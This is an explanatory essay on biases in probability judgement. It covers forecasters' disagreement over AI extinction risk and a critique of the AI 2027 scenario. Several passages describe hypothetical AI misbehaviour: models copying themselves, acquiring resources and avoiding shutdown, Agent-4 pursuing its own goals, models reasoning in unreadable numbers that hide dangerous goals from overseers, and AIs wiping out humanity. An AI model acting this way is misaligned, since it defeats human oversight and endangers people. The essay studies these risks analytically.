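Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies with much more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence about how often current models make these errors. Models still have one advantage over human subjects, who can't forget judging "war" before they judge six kinds of war. Psychologists usually compare separate groups of people for this reason, but researchers can ask the same model both questions in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't affect the second, and measure how much the wording alone changes its judgment.

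For people, the direction of the effect depends on the type of detail:

| Type of detail | Effect on judged probability | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible cause added to an outcome | Higher | Forecasters, students |
| A fitting trait or symptom added to an unlikely one | Higher | Students, doctors |
| Three or more outcomes judged separately | Total above 100% | Students, doctors, lawyers |
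| Two opposite outcomes judged separately | Total near 100% | Medical students, lawyers |
| More categories on the same list | Closer to equal shares | Students, decision analysts |
| Untypical, improbable examples | Lower | Lay people |
| Varied instead of similar examples | Higher | Lay people |
| An altered personal past, imagined repeatedly | Lower plausibility | Lay people |
| An emotional future event, imagined repeatedly | Higher plausibility | Lay people |

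## Experts on opposite sides of AI risk: a test of whether argument moves them

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or permanently cripple it, run from almost zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, names the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy as examples of the two extremes. In his survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Like the link between historians' theories and the what-ifs they reject, this is only a correlation. Reading about the danger may alarm people, or people already alarmed may read more about it. One way to find out is to have skeptics study the arguments for several weeks and see whether they change their minds.

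In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Tetlock's *Vita* lists a 2025 article from the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

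### Choosing the two camps

The project followed a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute held in 2022. Hadshar describes its 169 participants as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments before, and that a couple of months on a dozen topics was too little time to absorb them.

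For the new project, the institute recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the risk of extinction below 1% and had given good reasons. The institute also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the work, recommended most of them. The labels somewhat exaggerate the difference in attitude, since several skeptics said they were worried too, and one called a 1% risk high.

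This project can only show whether the participants' disagreement shrank. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the results can't show how closely people's theories predict their answers, as the surveys of historians can.

### Eight weeks of argument

The participants debated on an online forum, and each had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Both camps forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

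| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The strict definition explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

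Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not because of anything a skeptic had told them. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and regulators were starting to respond. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The skeptics' median forecast rose, but their average fell slightly.

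Neither camp was clearly more stubborn. The concerned group's median fell by 5 percentage points and the skeptics' rose by only 0.02, but the two changes were similar in odds. The concerned group's median odds went from 1:3 to 1:4, a fall by a factor of 1.33, while the skeptics' rose by a factor of 1.2.

There was no control group of similar people who followed the news but didn't debate. The news might explain all of the movement, or it might have hidden some effect of the arguments.

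Lack of understanding is a less likely explanation for the result than it was in 2022. In a survey at the end, each camp listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Knowing the arguments was evidently not enough to alarm these skeptics, which counts against the simplest reading of Field's correlation. Still, a person can summarize an argument without fully understanding why others find it convincing.

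Scholars in other adversarial collaborations report more change. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) found in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together and could react to the results, whereas the AI forecasters relied mostly on each other's reasoning about events decades away.

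### Questions that could change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that might change someone's forecast for 2100. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the probability of the event (C) and the probability of a catastrophe (U) if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person should believe if it did not happen, using

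P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U given not C)

This makes the answers almost automatically coherent, unlike the missile crisis experts' separate estimates of peace and war. The researchers could detect an inconsistency only when the numbers were impossible to reconcile, and they dropped 13 forecasts (2%) as incoherent.

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

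Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants who have the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two are 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30 points apart if METR found the abilities and 19 if it did not. If the chance that METR finds the abilities is 22%, a compromise between their two estimates, the expected gap is just under 22 points. Resolving the crux should therefore remove about one point of the disagreement, or roughly 5% on the logarithmic measure the researchers used.

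Much of this follows from the arithmetic rather than from closed minds. As in the archive example, Yael's current forecast is the weighted average of the two possible later ones. The expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, using Yael's 31.5% probability of the alarming result, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from Blake's lower estimate. Similarly, a skeptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The expected change can be small even when a surprising result would cause a large one.

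The skeptics did say this evidence would move them. If METR found the abilities, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned forecast would stay at 25%, because some in that camp would take the finding as a sign that danger was near, and others as a sign that the tests were working. If METR found nothing, the median concerned forecast would fall to about 23%.

Other questions would have widened the gap between the two groups. The most informative one for the concerned group was whether, before 2030, at least three of five named researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. All five work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If at least three did so, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question wouldn't change their forecasts. For the skeptics,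 the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

This resembles the experts' distrust of unwelcome archive finds, but the AI forecasters had a better reason for theirs. If a skeptic is right that alignment researchers are alarmed for bad reasons, those researchers could also become calm for bad reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that important new evidence had appeared.

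Participants also disagreed about what an event would mean. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such a boom would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Both camps included people who expected it to raise the risk and people who expected it to lower it. Some reasoned that an AI capable of producing so much growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it. Because these connecting principles were opposites, even an undisputed boom would not have settled the argument.

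People may not know how they will react, either. The concerned group first spent about ten minutes on a question about AI causing two deadly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The median participant said these disasters would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 37%. After the group spent about an hour on a more detailed version, the median answer was 17%, which was below their starting forecast. Most of the concerned participants had also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, but the reason they gave most often for lowering them was greater attention from policymakers.

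### Two ways to count the steps

The camps agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The camps disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

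Unpacking could have raised the thousand-year estimates, including the skeptics' 30%, because the survey divided the bad outcomes by type and by period.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that four disagreements about AI matter most: how soon it will far surpass humans, how likely it is to develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They think these disagreements reflect a difference in what people trust. Skeptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group think that AI is too unusual for past rates of change to be a good guide, and point out that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction.

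A concerned participant with the alias Teshi said the two camps multiply different chains of probabilities. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list what must go right for it to survive. If extinction needs four steps, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival needs four things to go right, each with a 93% chance, its probability is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which leaves 25% for extinction. The inputs are made up, but the results come close to the two camps' actual forecasts.

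The two results can't both be right, even if every number in both chains seems reasonable, because a 0.16% chance of extinction and a 75% chance of survival leave a quarter of the probability unexplained. The first calculation is correct only if every route to extinction passes through those four steps, since the probabilities of any other routes must be added. The second is correct only if humanity has no way to survive when one of the four things goes wrong. The disagreement is therefore partly about which outcome people treat as the default and which they think needs a long explanation.

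### How each camp explains the other

The skeptics' explanation of the concerned group's views resembles Tetlock and Lebow's warning about imagination. Blake thought concerned people found it much easier to picture disastrous futures than benign ones, and that this inflated their probability estimates. Blake also thought they spent too much time among like-minded people working through theories that would have little to do with reality. Another skeptic, Gus, distrusted thought experiments on principle after encountering many of them at college.

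Wesley, who was on the concerned side, told Blake that humans survived in very few of the many ways the future could go. In this view, the skeptics rely on reference classes, such as earlier technologies, that don't fit AI. Wesley added that different reference classes give different starting points, so nobody should start out extremely confident. Concerned participants also thought it was a mistake to wait for demonstrations of a danger that might be hard to reverse once it appeared.

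Concerned participants may have overestimated the probability of disaster because they unpacked it into many specific versions, and skeptics may have underestimated it because they left it vague. The project can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't randomly assign participants to a theory or to a way of dividing up the future. We would also expect two unbiased groups to still disagree after eight weeks of discussion if they started with different beliefs and received little new evidence.

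An experiment like those on the missile crisis would help more. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters from both camps to list specific ways AI might cause a catastrophe or ways humanity might avoid one, then ask everyone how likely each outcome is. If listing paths to catastrophe raised skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe as much as listing ways to avoid it lowered those of concerned forecasters, the way each camp habitually describes the future could account for part of the gap.

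### When the early forecasts come due

Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts were wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned reference page, reports that a follow-up that September found both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

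The experts' date for the mathematics competition was closer, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction. By the skeptics' own figures, faster progress of this kind should hardly change their minds. The median skeptic in the 2023 project put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't. This small difference is consistent with the skeptics' view that the main obstacles are robotics, an AI's motives and human resistance. But they also expected AI to take centuries to displace humans, and their ten-year error on the mathematics competition gives them a reason to reconsider their other dates.

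Because the participants recorded their conditional forecasts, others can later check whether they updated as they said they would. If METR has reported no such abilities by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast should drop from 25% to about 23%, even if AI seems to have come close.

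## AI 2027: what a detailed scenario can and cannot support

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and, within about a year, has machines that surpass people at everything. The story unfolds in dated episodes, which become monthly in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard at RAND, an American think tank.

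In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 has sped up progress on algorithms by 50%. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it in February. In March, Agent-3 codes better than any human engineer, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain then finds evidence that Agent-4 has goals of its own, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it restricts Agent-4 and switches to models that people can monitor more easily.

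Supplements on the website explain the forecasts behind the story. The timelines supplement estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Others cover how fast AI might progress after that and what goals AIs might develop.

The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending, and that they added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

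In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They built the supplement's simpler timeline model late in the process, when they already had a date in mind, so its agreement with the story is not independent confirmation of that date.

### The case for being specific

According to Lifland, a vague claim is more likely to be true than a specific one, but working through a specific claim can be useful even if it is unlikely. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's next scenario. The group wanted the United States and China in the scenario to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. When they wrote this down, they realized that the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance,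 and that much of it didn't exist. They added a crash program to the scenario to develop it, and changed their own policy priorities.

A specific story also lets readers find gaps that they could not find in the bare claim that AI might escape human control. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 does nothing in the slowdown ending while the committee locks its shared memory, since it could probably tell that it had been caught. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at corporate politics, or that the committee might have acted before Agent-4 noticed.

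Steve Newman questioned the speed of the last stage. AI 2027 estimates that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, would take about a hundred years without AI help, and it compresses this into roughly one. Newman objected that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If even 2% of that century's work can't be accelerated, that part alone takes two years. The scenario's authors endorse an answer from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher. He argues that by that stage the AIs are better than humans at every research task, so no task requires humans. He concedes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be an important bottleneck. The disagreement is therefore about whether better researchers could achieve much more with the same computers, which is a much narrower question than whether the story is believable.

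*AI 2027* also encouraged other people to write rival scenarios and offered prizes for the best ones. Lunt responded with his own forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, subtitled "Why AI isn't going to take over the world in 2027". Another writer, Yitzi, wrote a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay rapid AI progress into the next decade.

The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen in its *AI 2027* round-up of reactions and criticism. As an illustration, it gives each of three such shocks a 30% chance and leaves each out of the story because it is more likely not to happen. But if the shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is only 0.7³, or 34%. The chance that all three happen, as in Yitzi's version, is 0.3³, or about 3%. The remaining 63% is the chance that one or two happen, which matches neither story.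 A writer who picks the most likely option at every step can therefore produce a story that goes more smoothly than the future probably will.

This is why the authors could call 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though their median dates were later. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo recalled that his median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030 or 2032. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, so in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to correct this.

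One way to avoid the problem is to publish several scenarios. The UK's Government Office for Science did this in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six major uncertainties to make five contrasting futures. These overlap, and the office expects the real future to include elements of each, so readers can't treat them as a complete list whose probabilities add up to 100%.

Critics can also bet against a detailed scenario. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% confident. Tetlock is one of the possible judges.

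### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks AI 2027 persuades people mainly through its storytelling. He compares it to the Linda problem, in which a fitting detail makes a less probable description seem more probable. He also objects that AI 2027 doesn't analyze alternatives or estimate how likely they are. To illustrate how improbable the story is, he supposes that it needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which gives a probability of 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

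He reasonably suspects that readers make the same error as people do in the Linda problem, but he doesn't show that they do. A reader can find a long story plausible without committing the conjunction fallacy. To commit it, the reader would have to think, for instance, that a superhuman coder arriving in 2027 *and* AI then taking over is more probable than the coder arriving in 2027.

A bigger problem with the multiplication is that Marcus treats the steps as independent for simplicity. If a company had an AI that could replace its best engineers, an AI that could replace its researchers would be much more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 0.14%, which is still small but about 36 million times his figure.

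Marcus also conflates the claim that one late longshot would delay the whole timeline with the claim that one failed step would make the entire scenario fail. But a delayed scenario would still end in much the same way. Marcus says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years, so his near-zero figure can't be his estimate for every scenario of this kind.

Marcus's objection about causes is stronger. He says that each Agent is more impressive than the last, with no real account of how anyone builds it. AI 2027 does describe a method. OpenBrain gives a model much more time to think, keeps its best answers and trains a new model to reach them quickly, then repeats the process. This has worked for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. In the scenario, it spreads to other work because the models have learned to judge quality where there is no definite answer.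 The explanation depends on that ability, which Marcus thinks is missing. He doubts that anyone can produce reliable training data for questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go.

### The trend behind the date

The timeline model uses METR's measure of an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task the AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AI 2027 noted that this horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. It gave considerable weight to the possibility that the doublings would keep getting faster.

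Peter Johnson objected that such a trend makes the starting point almost irrelevant. He said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. To see why, suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This cannot exceed 40 months, however large *n* is. The table compares it with a steady trend, using a 2,000-hour working year as the target.

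| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a steady pace | Months if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 52 | 30 |
| 15 seconds | 19 | 76 | 35 |
| 15 milliseconds | 29 | 116 | 38 |

An AI that starts with a time horizon 60,000 times shorter arrives only eight months later. The authors admitted they had implemented this trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way that doesn't work for arbitrary starting points. But they argued that the acceleration was a real possibility for current systems, and that the evidence for it wouldn't apply to the sloth. They also said they had relied more on a second model, which estimates the time from good benchmark scores to useful work and depends much less on this assumption.

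Even with the realistic starting point in the first row, the assumption brings the date forward by almost two years. It is a connecting principle in mathematical form. A reader who rejects it should expect a later date, but not necessarily a different ending.

In July 2025 the authors made corrections to the model that moved its median back by a year and a half. That December they replaced a curve on the website that they had generated incorrectly. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He had put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

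### Four claims a scenario might support

People who argue about whether AI 2027 is realistic may be arguing about different things. It could be evidence for any of these claims:

- **The exact story will happen**, with roughly these steps in this order and at these times.
- **Some story of its class will happen.** Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to a range of serious risks. Many different stories fit that description.
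- **Each step is possible.**
- **The causal argument has no gap**, so that each step would follow from the earlier ones for the reasons the authors give.

The exact story in AI 2027 is improbable even for a reader who finds each step convincing. Suppose it has ten steps, and she thinks each has an 85% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The scenario's authors don't claim that the exact story is likely. In a comment on Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them called AI 2027 roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", so he thought there was about a 20% chance of events moving that fast or faster.

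The class of stories that lead to the same outcome can be much more probable than any one of them. AI research might become automated in 2031 instead of 2027, or a Chinese company might get there first. If there are six such alternatives that don't overlap, and each has an 8% chance, they add 48 points to the reader's 20% for the exact story, for a total of 68%. Showing that the exact story is improbable is therefore weak evidence that the class is improbable.

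The claim that each step is possible is much weaker, because even Marcus's eight lottery tickets could all win. It matters mainly to someone who thinks the outcome is impossible. Steps that are possible separately may also conflict. Anton Leicht, another critic, argued that AI companies need successful products to keep attracting investment, whereas in the story the most important development happens in private. The authors replied that private demonstrations could keep investors interested for the year or so that the companies need.

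An argument can have no gaps and still start from something that never happens. A gap in it also weakens any other route that relies on the same link. AI 2027 identifies one such link. In its story, advanced models stop reasoning in English and think in strings of numbers that people can't easily read. According to AI 2027, if the models that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people would notice dangerous goals much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". That would weaken every route in which people fail to notice an AI's dangerous goals, but not one in which they notice and carry on anyway.

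### How the earlier experiments apply to readers

A vivid story is most likely to distort a reader's estimate of the probability that the exact story happens. A reader who gives each of ten steps 85% when 75% would be right gives the whole story about 20% instead of 6%. An overly skeptical reader who gives each step 65% gives the whole story about 1%. These two readers differ by only 20 percentage points on each step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of almost 15.

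More detail doesn't always make a story more convincing. The nine supporting what-ifs in the first missile crisis experiment had no measurable effect, so AI 2027's many footnotes may persuade people less than Marcus fears. Steven Sloman found that atypical, improbable examples can make an outcome seem less likely. The race ending leaves behind bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves", sitting in offices and approving of whatever the AIs do. Marcus quotes this passage, and a reader who pictures it may find human extinction less believable.

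Listing routes could inflate the estimate for the whole class. In the unpacking experiment on the missile crisis, experts with a low need for closure added about four percentage points of excess probability for each kind of violence. An error of that size on each of the six extra routes above would account for 24 of the 68 points, leaving a correct total of 44%. Someone who lists only ways that people might keep control of AI could make the opposite mistake.

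Readers may also reject sound steps because they doubt the outcome those steps lead to. The surveys of historians suggest how this could happen, although they were correlational. Someone who is sure that current methods can't produce human-level AI may dismiss the claim that coding agents will speed up AI research, yet accept the same claim in a report on productivity. If his theory is well supported, it should lower his estimate for steps that depend on human-level AI, but it is a poor reason to doubt that a coding agent saves an engineer two days.

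For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test how people respond to news headlines that present AI as a catastrophic risk, describe its immediate harms or emphasize its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

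This shows that even a short narrative can change how people feel about AI risk. But headlines lack the detail of a scenario, the participants weren't experts, and worrying about something is different from thinking it probable. So applying the findings on the missile crisis and Canada to experts who read AI 2027 means extrapolating from other fields.

The two endings would make a more direct test easy to run, because both follow from the same events up to the committee's decision. Researchers could randomly assign experts to read one ending or the other, then ask everyone how likely the shared events are. The endings are fiction and contain no evidence about those events, so the two groups should give the same answers on average. If experts who read the extinction ending rated Agent-3 as less likely than those who read the slowdown ending, they would be judging the earlier events by the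 ending.

### What the authors' gradings test

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the authors compared the first part of the story with what happened. They turned each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the story and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. Some of the results were as follows:

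| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Taken individually, the 15 predictions give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. The baseline also matters. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model that matched the story's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve the authors had originally published.

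The authors then used the pace to adjust the dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had also dropped some old predictions that reality had fallen well behind, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They called a prediction about public concern their biggest error, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They also thought the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. China did not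 seem to have merged its leading AI projects as in the story, although Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, close to the six months predicted.

Their forecasts moved later during 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for a milestone close to the superhuman coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AIs rapidly improve AI research and so produce still better AIs.

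The exact scenario has already failed, because China did not act as it does in the story. The gradings are more useful as a test of whether AI is progressing fast enough for some later version of the story to happen. They are evidence against the expectation that AI would stall in 2025.

But measuring pace treats a missed prediction as a delay, which makes it easy for forecasters to claim they were wrong only about the timing. The AI 2027 team reduces this risk by also checking whether events are going in a different direction, and by publishing new dates that could also prove wrong. They have also made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows it down, a missed date won't count against them, which is fair because they stated the condition in advance.

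The gradings are much weaker evidence about whether AI will escape human control. AI 2027 explains that its forecasts through 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while its later ones depend on AIs speeding up AI research and are much less certain. The same trends could also appear in scenarios that end well. Suppose someone gives equal probability to fast progress that people control, fast progress that they don't control, and a stall. If either kind of fast progress had a 50% chance of producing the observed pace and a stall had a 10% chance, the probabilities become 45%, 45% and 9%. Loss of control rises from 33% to 45%, but it is still no more likely than fast progress under control.

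A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that benchmark scores are easy to look up, but there is no comparable score for whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Better tools for examining models might eventually provide one. Until then, the most reliably graded predictions will be about capabilities and money, and their accuracy doesn't show which ending is more likely.

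### How to read a detailed scenario

These steps deal with the four claims separately:

1. Before reading, write down how likely you think the broad outcome is by a given date, and how likely you think it is not to happen. The two figures should add up to 100%.
2. To judge the exact story, divide it into steps, estimate each one's probability given the earlier steps, and multiply. Ignore details that could change without affecting the ending.
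3. To judge the class, define it in one sentence, then list the other routes to the outcome and the ways it might be avoided, in equal detail. Make all the probabilities add up to 100%, and if they don't at first, write down which ones you changed.
4. For each step you think impossible, ask whether you would also reject it in a story with an ending you liked. If not, estimate it again.
5. To look for a gap, find the causal link with the weakest support and check which of the other routes need it too.
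6. Choose a dated prediction on which this story and its closest rival disagree, and record how far each possible result would change your estimates.
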